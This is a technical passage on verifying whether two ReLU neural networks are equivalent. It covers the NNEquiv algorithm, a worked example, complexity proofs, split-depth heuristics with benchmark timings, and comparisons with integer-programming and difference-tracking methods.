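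The new version lets a query name several networks. The query can also mark two of them as the same file, or as having the same structure but different weights, as is typical after retraining or quantisation. A verifier can then use its results for one network to speed up its analysis of the other.

### One network after the other

NNEquiv keeps the networks separate and sends star sets through them in turn.

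1. Convert the input set to a star set with centre c, generator matrix G and predicate P.
2. Push this star set through R, splitting it at unstable neurons as in the single-network algorithm. Each finished piece has a centre c_R, a generator matrix G_R and a predicate P_R, which consists of P and the inequalities added by the splits.
3. For each finished piece, store c_R and G_R. Then go back to the original c and G and combine them with the predicate P_R. The resulting star set contains the inputs that follow this path through R.
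4. Push that star set through T. Splits in T add further inequalities, so each piece that finishes T has a predicate P_T at least as strict as P_R, together with a centre c_T and a generator matrix G_T.
5. Compare c_R + G_Rα with c_T + G_Tα for all α in P_T. If the outputs violate the equivalence property for some α, the networks are not equivalent. If every piece passes, they are.

Each network runs through its own layers at its own width, so neither needs padding or larger matrices. A piece that has finished R goes back on the same working list as the others, and the program can find a counterexample before it has enumerated all of R. The same procedure works for three or more networks, each starting from the predicates the previous one produced.

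NNEquiv only follows paths through T that are possible for the inputs in the current piece of R. A simpler method would enumerate the two networks independently and then intersect every piece of R with every piece of T. If each network had 1,000 pieces, this would take a million intersections, most of them probably empty. NNEquiv avoids most of these, but it has to start T again from the first layer for each piece of R.

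There are still more pieces than for either network alone, because the planes of both networks cut up the input space. Each final piece contains inputs that share a path through R and a path through T. Ferlez and Shoukry use a bound on the number of regions, which is 2,369,936 for the first layer of one ACAS Xu network. For the first layers of two such networks, which have 100 planes in total, the bound is 79,375,496, about 33 times as high. Teuber and colleagues expect the actual number to stay far below the worst case, as it does for a single network, but say that two networks certainly require more splits.

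A verifier can also list the paths first and check the property afterwards. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues, 2022) translates a network into an ordinary program and uses dynamic symbolic execution, a software testing technique, to find all the paths that some input can follow. For a network with 38 ReLUs, finding the paths took 15 hours, and checking network equivalence on them took 5 minutes and 25 seconds. Without the list, the same check took 43 minutes with the logic solver MathSAT and almost six days with another solver, Z3. Listing the paths is therefore slower than using MathSAT for one property. But the list can be reused, and if every check took about as long as this one, it would save time compared with MathSAT from about the 24th property onwards.

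### Why the outputs correspond

The comparison in step 5 is only valid if the same α stands for the same input in both networks. Teuber and colleagues prove this as a theorem. For every piece that finishes both networks,

{ (R(x), T(x)) : x = c + Gα, α ∈ P_T } = { (c_R + G_Rα, c_T + G_Tα) : α ∈ P_T }.

The left-hand side is the set of output pairs that the two networks produce on the inputs in the piece. By the theorem, this set equals the right-hand side, which is the set of pairs that the program computes from its stored centres and generators.

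The proof uses the two properties that make enumeration exact for a single network. First, the formula of a finished piece gives the network's output on the input c + Gα for every α in the piece's predicate. Second, the union of the finished pieces' predicates is the program's initial predicate.

For any α in P_T, let x = c + Gα. The piece entered T with the original c and G, so the first property gives T(x) = c_T + G_Tα. By the second property, α is also in P_R. The piece entered R with the same c and G, so R(x) = c_R + G_Rα. The two formulas therefore give the networks' outputs for the same input x.

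The second property also guarantees that the comparison misses no inputs. The predicates P_R together cover P, and the predicates P_T for each P_R together cover that P_R, so every input in the original set belongs to at least one final piece.

Step 3 must return to the original c and G. If the program sent the output of R into T, it would compute T(R(x)), which is a different function, and R's output usually wouldn't match the number of inputs T takes. The variables α must also stay unchanged. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) describes a similar benefit of keeping the same variables when a neural network controls a machine. Star sets preserve the relationship between the machine's state and the controller's commands because the same variables define both.

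If the program uses approximations, the right-hand side may contain additional pairs that the networks never produce.

### The running pair

The input set is the unit square, and α is the input itself. Enumerating the paths of R gives the same two pieces as before. The output is 2x₁ where x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ + x₂ where x₂ ≥ x₁.

The program then sends both pieces through T. The first neuron of T has the input x₁ + x₂, which is never negative, so the neuron is always on. The second has the input x₁ − 0.8x₂ and switches along the line x₁ = 0.8x₂.

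On the piece with x₂ ≤ x₁, the smallest value of x₁ − 0.8x₂ is 0, at the corner (0, 0), so the second neuron is always on. The program doesn't split this piece, and T outputs 2x₁ + 0.2x₂. On the piece with x₂ ≥ x₁, the value ranges from −0.8 at (0, 1) to 0.2 at (1, 1), so the neuron is unstable and the program splits the piece in two, turning R's two pieces into three.

| Part of the square | Share of the area | Output of R | Output of T | T − R | Largest deviation |
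|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ x₁ | 50% | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ | 0.2x₂ | 0.2 at (1, 1) |
| 0.8x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | 10% | x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ | x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 0.2 at (1, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 0.8x₂ | 40% | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 |

The largest deviation is 0.2, at the corner (1, 1), where R gives 2 and T gives 2.2. Since ε-equivalence requires the deviation to be less than ε on every input, R and T are ε-equivalent exactly when ε is greater than 0.2. On 40% of the square, the two networks give the same output because the neuron with the changed weight is off in both.

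The middle row shows why the comparison has to use P_T instead of P_R. Here the program compares x₁ + x₂ with 2x₁ + 0.2x₂. If it compared them on the whole piece with x₂ ≥ x₁, it would find a deviation of 0.8 at (0, 1). But T's second neuron is off at that corner, so T does not follow the formula 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ there, and both networks give 1.

When the property fails, the method can describe all the inputs that violate it. For ε = 0.1, adding the condition T(x) − R(x) ≥ 0.1 to the first predicate leaves the triangle with 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁. Adding it to the second leaves a thin triangle with x₁ between 0.8x₂ + 0.1 and x₂. The two triangles together cover 15% of the square. Teuber and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to retrain a network after a failed proof, and note that sampling from such regions could produce counterexamples efficiently.

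### Checking the finished pieces

For ε-equivalence in the Chebyshev norm, the program needs the largest deviation in any single output. Both outputs are affine functions of the same α, so it can subtract one from the other:

(c_R + G_Rα) − (c_T + G_Tα) = (c_R − c_T) + (G_R − G_T)α.

The result is a new star set with centre c_R − c_T, generator matrix G_R − G_T and predicate P_T. The program finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate and checks that they all lie strictly between −ε and ε. (The first line of this calculation in the paper contains a misprint, with G_T in place of G_R. Taken literally, it would cancel all the generators and make the difference constant. The next line has the correct G_R − G_T.)

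The program first tries the closed formula for zonotopes. On the first piece of the running pair, R − T is −0.2α₂. Since α₂ lies between 0 and 1, the formula gives the exact range, −0.2 to 0. On the middle piece, R − T is −α₁ + 0.8α₂. The smallest box around this piece is the whole unit square, so the formula gives −1 to 0.8. This range is too loose to prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.3, so the program then uses linear programming. The solver includes the inequalities 0.8α₂ ≤ α₁ ≤ α₂ and finds the exact range, −0.2 to 0.

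Top-1 equivalence depends on which output of each network is the largest, so subtracting their outputs is not enough. For each class j, the program adds inequalities to P_T that make output j of R at least as large as every other output of R. This cuts the piece into one part per class, some of which may be empty. To check that output j is also the largest in T throughout part j, the program maximises output i minus output j of T for every other class i. If all of these maxima are below zero, output j of T is always the largest in that part.

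With O output classes, this takes up to O(O − 1) linear programs for every finished piece, or 90 for a network that recognises the ten digits. Checking ε-equivalence takes at most two per output, or 20 for the same network. For top-1 equivalence, Teuber and colleagues also mention the alternative of giving the whole comparison to a solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

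The networks in the running pair each have one output, but adding a second output that always equals 2.1 would turn them into classifiers. R's first output never exceeds 2, so R always chooses the second class. In the part for the second class, the maximum difference between T's first and second outputs is 2.2 − 2.1 = 0.1, at (1, 1). This is positive, so the networks are not top-1 equivalent. If the second output were always 2.3, the maximum difference would be −0.1, and the program would prove that the networks are top-1 equivalent.

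Requiring the maxima to be below zero is slightly too strict when classes tie. Suppose a program compares a network with an identical copy, and two classes are tied on some input. That input belongs to the parts for both classes, and the largest lead in each is exactly zero, so the test does not prove that the copies are equivalent. Teuber and colleagues accept a maximum of zero in their 2024 paper on VeryDiff, which fits a definition that requires T to preserve R's ties.

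### Thin slices

NNEquiv has particular trouble comparing two very similar networks. The second neuron of R switches along x₁ = x₂, and the second neuron of T switches along x₁ = 0.8x₂. The slice between these lines takes up 10% of the square, and it gets thinner as the two networks' weights get closer.

For example, suppose someone rounds the weights of T to 16-bit numbers, so that 0.8 becomes about 0.7998. Comparing T with its 16-bit copy produces a slice between x₁ = 0.7998x₂ and x₁ = 0.8x₂, which is at most 0.0002 wide and covers about a ten-thousandth of the square. The networks differ by no more than 0.0002 there, but exact enumeration has to treat the slice as a separate piece.

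These slices multiply in larger networks. Ten neurons can split a box with ten or more input dimensions into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. If the second network has a slightly shifted copy of each neuron's plane, each plane and its copy can divide the box into three parts instead of two, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces. All but 1,024 of them are thin in at least one direction.

A piece can also be a single point. On the first piece of the running pair, where x₂ ≤ x₁, the minimum of x₁ − 0.8x₂ is exactly zero. If rounding makes the solver return a tiny negative number, the program treats T's second neuron as unstable and splits the piece. One resulting piece must satisfy x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8x₂, which only the point (0, 0) does.

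A single network can have such degenerate pieces too, but comparing a network with a near copy of itself makes them common, because almost every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same plane.

Floating-point solvers are unreliable on very small sets because their rounding errors can be as large as the sets. Teuber and colleagues saw one solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on which problems it had solved before. At other times it reported that the problem was infeasible, meaning that no point satisfied the constraints.

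If the solver classifies an empty piece as feasible, the program only wastes time on it, but if the solver classifies a non-empty piece as infeasible, the program discards inputs without comparing them and could miss a counterexample. To reduce the risk of the second mistake, NNEquiv uses 64-bit numbers by default and checks the result at least once with an exact solver before it discards a piece as infeasible. The exact solver stores numbers as fractions of whole numbers, so it makes no rounding errors.

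Losing one thin slice would often do little harm to a proof of ε-equivalence. ReLU networks are continuous, so the deviation inside a sufficiently thin slice is close to the deviation on its borders, which the neighbouring pieces include. In the running pair, the program would still find the deviation of 0.2 at (1, 1) without the middle piece, because that corner also belongs to the first piece. But if ε is only slightly larger than the deviation on the borders, the lost slice could contain the only counterexample, so the result would not be a proof.

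Wrong maxima are a more serious problem, since they could be far from the true deviation. Teuber and colleagues describe an exact check for feasibility but not for the maxima. They say their measures can prevent most numerical problems, and they list the effect of numerical errors as future work. For networks that differ only in rounded weights, they recommend the method of Paulsen and colleagues, which tracks the differences between the networks layer by layer.

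### How hard it is to decide equivalence

For a single ReLU network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input makes R and T differ by at least ε is also NP-complete. Deciding whether the two networks are ε-equivalent is the complement of this problem, so it is coNP-complete.

The proof that the problem is hard starts from the question of whether some input x to a single network N satisfies a list of linear constraints on x and on the output N(x). It turns any such question into one about whether two networks, R and T, are equivalent. R is N itself, and T contains a copy of N and some extra neurons that measure how well x satisfies the constraints.

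For each constraint of the form a·z ≤ b, where z is either the input or the output of N, the extra neurons compute

v = max(0, a·z − b + ε).

This value is at most ε if the constraint holds and greater than ε if it does not. Further ReLUs find the largest of these values, using the fact that max(0, a + max(0, b − a)) is the larger of a and b, or zero if both are negative. Call the result d. It is at most ε exactly when all the constraints hold. Finally, T adds

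d* = max(0, 2ε − d)

to every output of N. The outputs of R and T then differ by exactly d*, which is at least ε exactly when d is at most ε. An input therefore violates ε-equivalence if and only if it answers the original question.

As an example, take R from the running pair as N and ask whether its output reaches 1.9 anywhere on the unit square. Let ε = 0.1. The input set is fixed, so the only constraint is R(x) ≥ 1.9, which gives d = max(0, 2 − R(x)). The second network computes

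R(x) + max(0, 0.2 − max(0, 2 − R(x))).

Where R(x) is 1.8 or less, the added term is zero and the two networks agree. They differ by 0.1 where R(x) is 1.9, and by 0.2 at (1, 0), where R(x) is 2. They violate 0.1-equivalence exactly where R(x) is at least 1.9. T is only a little larger than N, so a fast algorithm for ε-equivalence would also verify single networks quickly.

The other half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP, which means that whenever a counterexample exists, there is short evidence of it that a computer can check quickly. Teuber and colleagues used the input itself as the evidence, which can be checked by running both networks on it and comparing the outputs. But inputs are real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need.

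Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, had found the same gap in Katz and colleagues' original proof for single networks, which also used an input as evidence. They fix it by using a path as evidence instead, which a single linear program can check. By a standard result about linear programs, if a counterexample follows the path, there is also one that can be written in a reasonable number of digits. They also repaired the translation from 3-SAT, in which some real-valued inputs satisfied the constraints without corresponding to any assignment of true and false.

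In their 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their earlier proof and note that the same repair works. For two networks, the evidence is a path through both. Each network is an affine function on this path, so linear programs can find the largest deviation in each output.

The same paper proves that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. The proof needs a different argument because a violation requires another class to have a strictly higher score in T, whereas a violation of ε-equivalence only has to reach ε. It first shows that verifying a single network is still NP-complete if every constraint is strict, such as a·z < b. It then builds two networks with two outputs each. R's first output is always 2 larger than its second, so R always chooses the first class. T computes the largest value of a·z − b over all the constraints and outputs this value and its negative.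 T chooses the second class only if the value is negative, which happens exactly when every constraint holds.

Both results concern the worst case for networks of arbitrary size. They place the two kinds of equivalence in the same complexity class, but checking one may still take longer than checking the other on a particular pair of networks.

Even checking whether two networks compute exactly the same function is hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues show that the check takes polynomial time if both networks have one hidden layer and their inputs are unrestricted, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more. Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent, because the limit that Froese and colleagues proved for verifying single networks also applies to comparing a network with two hidden layers to one that always outputs zero.

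## How NNEquiv chooses which neurons to split

The exact version of NNEquiv is too slow for most practical comparisons. Teuber and colleagues identified two bottlenecks, the number of splits and the time spent on linear programs, and built a series of versions to reduce both. Like nnenum, the later versions can enclose an unstable neuron in a parallelogram instead of splitting it. Every version processes the neurons in the same order, through R and then through T, so the main choice is how many to split on each path before approximating the rest.

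### The nine benchmark pairs

Few benchmarks for comparing two networks existed in 2021. Paulsen and colleagues had published pairs of networks that differ only in the precision of their weights, but Teuber and colleagues wanted pairs with larger differences and trained most of their own.

Four of the nine network pairs start from the ACAS Xu networks 1-1 and 1-2. Retraining each of these networks produced one test network with the same structure, and distillation produced a smaller one. The task was to prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.05.

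The other five pairs classify handwritten digits in images of 8 × 8 pixels, so the networks have 64 inputs instead of the usual 784. Two pairs use the smallest and largest networks from earlier work by Kleine Büning and colleagues, and two use larger networks trained by distillation. The task for these four pairs was top-1 equivalence. The fifth pair is a second version of one of the larger pairs, made for ε-equivalence with ε = 15.

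Teuber and colleagues trained the networks so that each pair was likely to be equivalent on some part of the input space. For each pair, they then chose an input region whose size made it hard for the exact version to verify, so that the improvements could have a noticeable effect. This choice also made the later comparison with another tool harder for NNEquiv.

Each run used one processor thread and had a three-hour limit. The table gives the total time for all nine pairs, using the median of three runs for each.

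| Version | Strategy | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NNEquiv-E | split every unstable neuron | 54,390 |
| NNEquiv-F | approximate, and split the first unstable neuron after each failure | 2,489 |
| NNEquiv-A | as F, with smaller linear programs | 1,631 |
| NNEquiv-M | split to the greatest depth any earlier path needed, then approximate | 19,191 |
| NNEquiv-L | split to one less than the previous path's depth, then approximate | 1,553 |
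| NNEquiv-O | split to the right depth, known in advance, then approximate | 635 |

The exact version took about 15 hours in total, while NNEquiv-L, the fastest usable version, took 26 minutes, a 35-fold speedup. The speedup is probably smaller on ordinary input regions, because the test regions were chosen for being hard for the exact version. This selection affects comparisons among the approximating versions less.

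### Approximating both networks

NNEquiv-E uses the zonotope filter that Bak and colleagues developed to avoid solving some linear programs. NNEquiv-F sends an approximating zonotope through the two networks, R and T, and applies the classic refinement loop. This cut the total time from 15 hours to 41 minutes.

The running pair shows how the method can save a piece. On the unit square, the zonotope for R contains every value in 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + [0, 0.5]. The second neuron of T has an input between −0.8 and 1, so its parallelogram has slope 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and height 0.44. The zonotope for T contains every value in

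1.56x₁ + 0.56x₂ + [0, 0.44].

The two error intervals are independent, so the computed difference T − R ranges from −0.5 to 0.56. This proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.6 without any splits, but not for ε = 0.3, although the true deviation is at most 0.2.

To prove the property for ε = 0.3, the program splits the second neuron of R along x₁ = x₂. On the half with x₂ ≤ x₁, the second neuron of T is always on, and T − R is exactly 0.2x₂. On the other half, that neuron's input ranges from −0.8 to 0.2, which gives a slope of 0.2 and a height of 0.16. The difference therefore lies in

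0.2x₁ − 0.16x₂ + [0, 0.16],

which ranges from −0.16 to 0.2 on this half. Both halves pass, so the proof needs two final pieces where exact enumeration needs three.

The proof works only because the program computes accurate neuron ranges after the split. The smallest box around either triangle is still the whole square, so the closed formula for zonotopes would again put the input of T's second neuron between −0.8 and 1. The bound on the deviation would then stay at 0.56 on both halves, and the program would have to split T's neuron as well. NNEquiv therefore uses linear programs to find the ranges for its parallelograms once a piece has gone through an exact split.

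Approximation also creates ghost splits, where a neuron looks unstable but isn't. For a pair based on ACAS Xu network 1-1, Teuber and colleagues plotted the share of neurons in each layer whose range contains zero. The approximate calculation marked many more neurons as unstable than the exact one did. The program cannot easily distinguish ghost splits from real ones.

As with a single network, only the first unstable neuron on a piece is certain to need a split, because no approximation comes before it. Later neurons in the same layer also have error-free ranges, because they don't depend on the first neuron's output, but splitting the first neuron may make them stable. A split in one network can also make a neuron in the other stable. The second neurons of R and T are both unstable on the whole square, but after the program splits R's second neuron, T's second neuron is unstable on only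 one of the two halves.

Splitting the first unstable neuron is therefore never wasted for exact enumeration, though splitting a different neuron may tighten the final bound more.

### Smaller linear programs

The error variables of approximated neurons can appear in the constraints and in the quantities to maximise, which slows the linear-programming solver. NNEquiv-A removes them before calling the solver.

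Let α₁ to α_I be the input variables and α_{I+1} to α_m the error variables. A constraint then has the form

(g₁α₁ + … + g_Iα_I) + (g_{I+1}α_{I+1} + … + g_mα_m) ≤ c.

Let s be the smallest value that the second bracket can take. Each error variable has its own fixed bounds, so the closed formula for zonotopes gives s immediately. The program replaces the constraint with

g₁α₁ + … + g_Iα_I ≤ c − s.

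For example, suppose α₁ is an input variable, α₂ is an error variable, and both lie between −1 and 1. The constraint α₁ + 0.3α₂ ≤ 0.5 becomes α₁ ≤ 0.8, because 0.3α₂ is at least −0.3.

The replacement is sound because it only enlarges the set. Any pair that satisfies the original constraint has α₁ ≤ 0.5 − 0.3α₂, which is at most 0.8, so it satisfies the new constraint too. The replacement therefore removes no inputs and cannot cause the program to miss a counterexample.

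The program loses the link between the two variables, which can make later bounds looser. For example, α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = 1 satisfies the new constraint but violates the original one, whose left-hand side would be 1.1. Under the original constraint, the maximum of α₁ + α₂ is 1.2, at α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 1. With the shortcut, the solver maximises only the input part, which gives 0.8, and the program adds the largest possible error, 1, to get a valid but looser bound of 1.8.

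If the constraint comes from a split, the two halves can also overlap. The other half has α₁ + 0.3α₂ ≥ 0.5, which becomes α₁ ≥ 0.2. Inputs with α₁ between 0.2 and 0.8 then belong to both halves, so the program processes them twice.

The shortcut loses nothing as long as no constraint contains an error variable, because the solver could then choose the inputs and errors independently anyway. A split at the first unstable neuron adds a constraint without error variables. But the constraints in a top-1 check compare the scores of R with each other, and approximated scores contain error variables.

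With the shortcut, the linear programs have no more variables than the network has inputs (5 for ACAS Xu and 64 for the digit classifiers). Total time fell by about a third, from 2,489 seconds to 1,631, so the smaller linear programs saved more time than the looser bounds added.

### When refinement costs more than enumeration

Refinement from the top wastes the work done in every failed attempt. Teuber and colleagues used a simple model to work out when this waste makes the approach slower than exact enumeration.

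The splits form a binary tree. The root is the whole input set, each inner node is a split, and each leaf is a piece of the input set that has passed through both networks. If P is the set of paths from the root to the leaves, the tree has |P| leaves, |P| − 1 splits and 2|P| − 2 edges.

Moving a piece along an edge, from one split to the next, takes time t_descend. Checking a finished piece for equivalence takes time t_check. Exact enumeration travels along every edge once and checks every leaf once, so its cost is about

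|P| · (t_check + 2t_descend).

An approximation may already be good enough for the proof at some node above the leaves. Cutting each path at the first such node gives P*, a smaller set of shorter paths that is sufficient for the proof. For the pair of networks in the running example, P contains three paths. P* contains two paths with ε = 0.3 and only the root with ε = 0.6.

Refinement from the top finds exactly the paths in P*, but it runs a check at every inner node as well as at every leaf. There are almost as many inner nodes as leaves, so the number of checks nearly doubles. Even if the approximations themselves took no time, the cost would be about

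|P*| · (2t_check + 2t_descend).

Setting this above the cost of exact enumeration and rearranging shows that refinement is slower when

|P| / |P*| < 2(t_check + t_descend) / (t_check + 2t_descend).

The right-hand side is always between 1 and 2. It is close to 1 if checks take almost no time and close to 2 if they take nearly all of it.

As an invented example, suppose exact enumeration has 1,000 paths, a check takes 3 milliseconds and a descent takes 1 millisecond. Enumeration then takes about 5 seconds, and the right-hand side of the inequality is 8/5, or 1.6. If P* contains 800 paths, refinement takes about 6.4 seconds, so it is slower even though it ends with 200 fewer pieces. If P* contains 500 paths, refinement takes 4 seconds and is faster. The two methods take equal time when P* contains 625 paths.

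Refinement is therefore less useful when checks are slow. A top-1 check on a digit classifier can need several times as many linear programs as an ε-equivalence check, so approximation has to remove a larger share of the paths before it saves time. A small ε also makes refinement less useful because the proofs succeed only deep in the tree, where P* is nearly as large as P.

In this model, refinement never takes more than twice as long as enumeration, because P* never contains more paths than P. Real runs can exceed this bound because each failed attempt also has to push an approximated set through the rest of both networks. Across the nine pairs combined, though, refinement reduced the number of paths by far more than a factor of two and was much faster than enumeration.

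### The oracle

The ideal strategy would make exactly the splits that each path needs, approximate the rest, and succeed at the first attempt. It would follow only the paths in P* and check each of them once, at a cost of about

|P*| · (t_check + 2t_descend).

In the invented example with 800 shortened paths, the ideal strategy takes 4 seconds, compared with 6.4 for refinement and 5 for enumeration. It is never slower than either if approximation takes little time.

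Teuber and colleagues simulated this strategy as NNEquiv-O. They first ran NNEquiv-A and recorded the depth at which the proof succeeded on each path. Then they ran the program again with this list of depths, known as an oracle. The second run took 635 seconds, not counting the time needed to produce the list. NNEquiv-O is not a practical tool, because producing the list requires finishing the proof, but its running time shows roughly how fast the program could become if a heuristic always predicted the right depth.

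The simulation also tests the cost model, which predicts that refinement from the top takes at most twice as long as the oracle. NNEquiv-A took 2.6 times as long, so the model must leave out a substantial amount of time on at least some of the pairs. Failed approximations take time, and a check on a large set near the root may take longer than one on a small piece, whereas the model assumes that every check takes the same time.

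### Predicting the depth

A practical heuristic has to estimate the depth from the paths the program has already explored. For the retrained copy of ACAS Xu network 1-1, Teuber and colleagues plotted the depth at which the proof succeeded on each path, in the order the program explored them. Runs of paths that needed many splits alternated with runs that needed fewer. One likely reason is that consecutive paths tend to share most of their splits and so cover neighbouring inputs.

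NNEquiv-L uses these phases by starting each path at one less than the previous path's depth. Subtracting one makes the prediction optimistic. Without it, the program would never try a shallower depth, even when one had become sufficient.

NNEquiv-M instead uses the greatest depth that any earlier path needed. This avoids most failed checks, but it took nearly 12 times as long as NNEquiv-A. Teuber and colleagues presume that it overestimated the depth and so created too many paths.

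Predicting too many splits can create far more work than predicting too few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region needs only 5 splits. A prediction of 4 leads to one failed check and one more split. A prediction of 15 makes the program split the region ten more times along each path, which could turn one piece into as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because the running maximum can never fall, a single difficult path early in the search can cause all the easy regions that follow to be split just as deeply. NNEquiv-L also splits too much just after a series of paths that needed many splits, but its prediction drops by one with each path until a check fails.

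Even so, NNEquiv-L reduced the total by only 78 seconds, or 5%. This may be partly because about half of the splits in a binary tree are in the last level. In the earlier example, where every path needs ten splits, refinement from the top fails 1,023 times, and a program that always starts at depth nine still fails 512 times. The optimistic prediction therefore avoids only about half of the failures, though these include the ones near the root, where the sets are largest.

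A gain of 5% over nine pairs is weak evidence that the previous path's depth is a good predictor in general. Nearly half of NNEquiv-L's total comes from one pair of large digit classifiers, so different benchmarks could easily change the result. The slowdown with the running maximum is much too large to attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

NNEquiv-L took 26 minutes, still 2.4 times as long as the oracle. Depth prediction is therefore worth improving, but even with a perfect predictor the program would take about 11 minutes (635 seconds). The oracle keeps the original order of splits and the original parallelograms, so getting far below that time on these pairs would require tighter approximations, a better order of splits or faster individual steps.

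### Later work on choosing splits

Teuber and colleagues listed better refinement heuristics as future work in 2021. Their next tool, VeryDiff, halves the range of one input when a proof fails. It does not split neurons or predict a depth. It picks the input by estimating how strongly each one influences the output bounds, which takes two additional matrix multiplications per layer. Halving the range can tighten these bounds directly, and it can also make unstable neurons stable, which removes their approximation errors. With input splitting, Teuber and colleagues could no longer guarantee completeness, and in 2024 they again left a detailed study of refinement strategies to future work.

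A closely related problem is global robustness, which requires a network to give similar outputs on any two similar inputs. A verifier for this property compares two runs of one network, whereas NNEquiv compares two networks on one input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents a tool called SABRE, which splits the problem into two cases according to which run gives a chosen neuron the larger input. To choose the neuron, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the bound on the output difference, using the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose solutions bound the original's optimum.

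On 230 ACAS Xu problems, a method without splitting proved 42. Of the remaining 188, SABRE proved 67 within seven minutes each. A version that randomly chose which differences to split proved 44, while two versions that split individual neurons proved 12 and 9. On these problems, the kind of quantity split mattered more than how well the candidates were ranked.

SABRE's advantage does not hold on CIFAR, a set of small colour images, where it proved 23 problems and the two versions that split individual neurons proved 28 and 31. SABRE did worst when the two inputs were closest together, proving 5 problems against 16 for each of the others, but at the largest distance tested it proved 8 against 4. It is also incomplete, because knowing which run has the larger value does not determine whether the neuron is on or off in either run.

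SABRE relies on every neuron having a counterpart in the other run. Neurons in a retrained network with the same structure as the original also have counterparts, so a similar way of splitting might work for the two retrained ACAS Xu pairs. Neurons in the smaller, distilled networks have no obvious counterparts in the originals.

Research on single networks has put more effort into choosing each neuron to split, because a poor choice near the root can force the verifier to repeat work in many branches below it. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) simulates splits before choosing a neuron and keeps the facts learned from the simulations. Recent verifiers usually use a heuristic called Filtered Smart Branching.

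*Learning to Split* criticises heuristics that stay fixed throughout a search and treat every verification problem in isolation. Its reinforcement-learning method adjusts its choices during the search and learns from splits that worked on earlier problems. NNEquiv-L also uses past results, but only the depth of the last path. When someone checks the same pair of networks on many input regions, a heuristic could learn from much more, including which neurons were worth splitting in earlier proofs.

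## NNEquiv against integer programming and interval analysis

NNEquiv appeared in 2021, a year after two other approaches to comparing networks. MILPEquiv encodes the whole comparison as one optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver. ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff track the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Teuber and colleagues tested NNEquiv against MILPEquiv and ReluDiff, and the ranking depended heavily on which pair of networks was being compared.

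### One integer program for both networks

Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, described the method that later work calls MILPEquiv. It writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The affine layers are already linear. Each ReLU gets an extra variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let s be the neuron's input, y its output, and m and M a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound on s. Six inequalities then describe the ReLU:

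y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  s ≤ Mδ,

s ≥ m(1 − δ),  y − s ≤ −m(1 − δ),  y ≤ Mδ.

If δ = 0, the inequalities give s ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, so y = 0. If δ = 1, they give s ≥ 0, y ≤ s and y ≥ s, so y = s. In both cases the other inequalities add nothing beyond the bounds m and M.

The program encodes both networks with shared input variables and maximises a score d for how badly an input violates equivalence. For ε-equivalence, d is the norm of the difference between the outputs. Each absolute value needs one more binary variable to select the sign, and the Chebyshev norm needs one per output to select the largest entry. For top-1 equivalence, d is T's highest score minus T's score for R's top class, and binary variables identify R's top class and T's highest score. The networks are top-1 equivalent if d is never positive.

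Integer programs cannot contain strict inequalities, so the encoding requires R's winner to lead by at least a small fixed margin, and the check skips inputs where the lead is smaller. Kleine Büning and colleagues also define top-k equivalence, a weaker property that only requires R's winner to have one of T's k highest scores. They maximise d rather than only checking for a violation, because the maximum also measures how far the networks are from being equivalent.

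In the running pair, the input s of each network's first neuron is never negative on the unit square, so y = s and the neuron needs no binary variable. Each network's second neuron needs one. In R, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) uses δ_R, and its input lies between −1 and 1. In T, ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂) uses δ_T, and its input lies between −0.8 and 1.

A typical solver starts by letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1. The six inequalities then allow exactly the points in the triangle around the ReLU, and star sets can represent the same triangle. For the running pair, the relaxed program bounds T − R between −0.5 and 0.56, the same range that NNEquiv gets from zonotopes without any splits. The solver then branches by fixing a δ at 0 or 1. With δ_T = 0, T − R is at most 0, and with δ_T = 1 it is at most 0.2. Fixing δ_R in the same way shows that R never exceeds T. The largest deviation is therefore 0.2, which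 agrees with path enumeration.

Every binary variable can double the work, and Kleine Büning and colleagues found that the number of integer variables seemed to affect the runtime most. Their program therefore computes tight bounds first, using interval arithmetic and then small integer programs that cover two layers at a time, with a limit of 20 seconds each. A neuron needs no δ if the bounds show that it is always on or always off.

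They tested the method on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. For each of five dense clusters of training images, they searched for the largest region around its centre on which a compressed network stays top-1 equivalent to the original. The searches took between a minute and half an hour on a laptop. Pruning up to half of the weights left the regions roughly the same size, while pruning 80% or 90% made them much smaller. When the inputs were unrestricted, the solver always found a counterexample within a minute, but such inputs need not look like digits. A counterexample closer to the training images was more useful because it showed a digit that the original network had misclassified.

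### Tracking the difference

ReluDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues, works only if R and T have the same structure, so that every neuron in R has a counterpart in T. It can compare a network with its pruned version, because a missing connection is a weight of zero, but not with a distilled network that has fewer layers.

For each pair of neurons, ReluDiff bounds the value in R, the value in T and the difference between them. The bounds are symbolic intervals, whose lower and upper ends are linear formulas in the inputs for as long as possible. Suppose a neuron has value n in R and n + Δ in T, and its connection to a neuron in the next layer has weight w in R and w′ in T. The connection then contributes

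w′(n + Δ) − wn = w′Δ + (w′ − w)n

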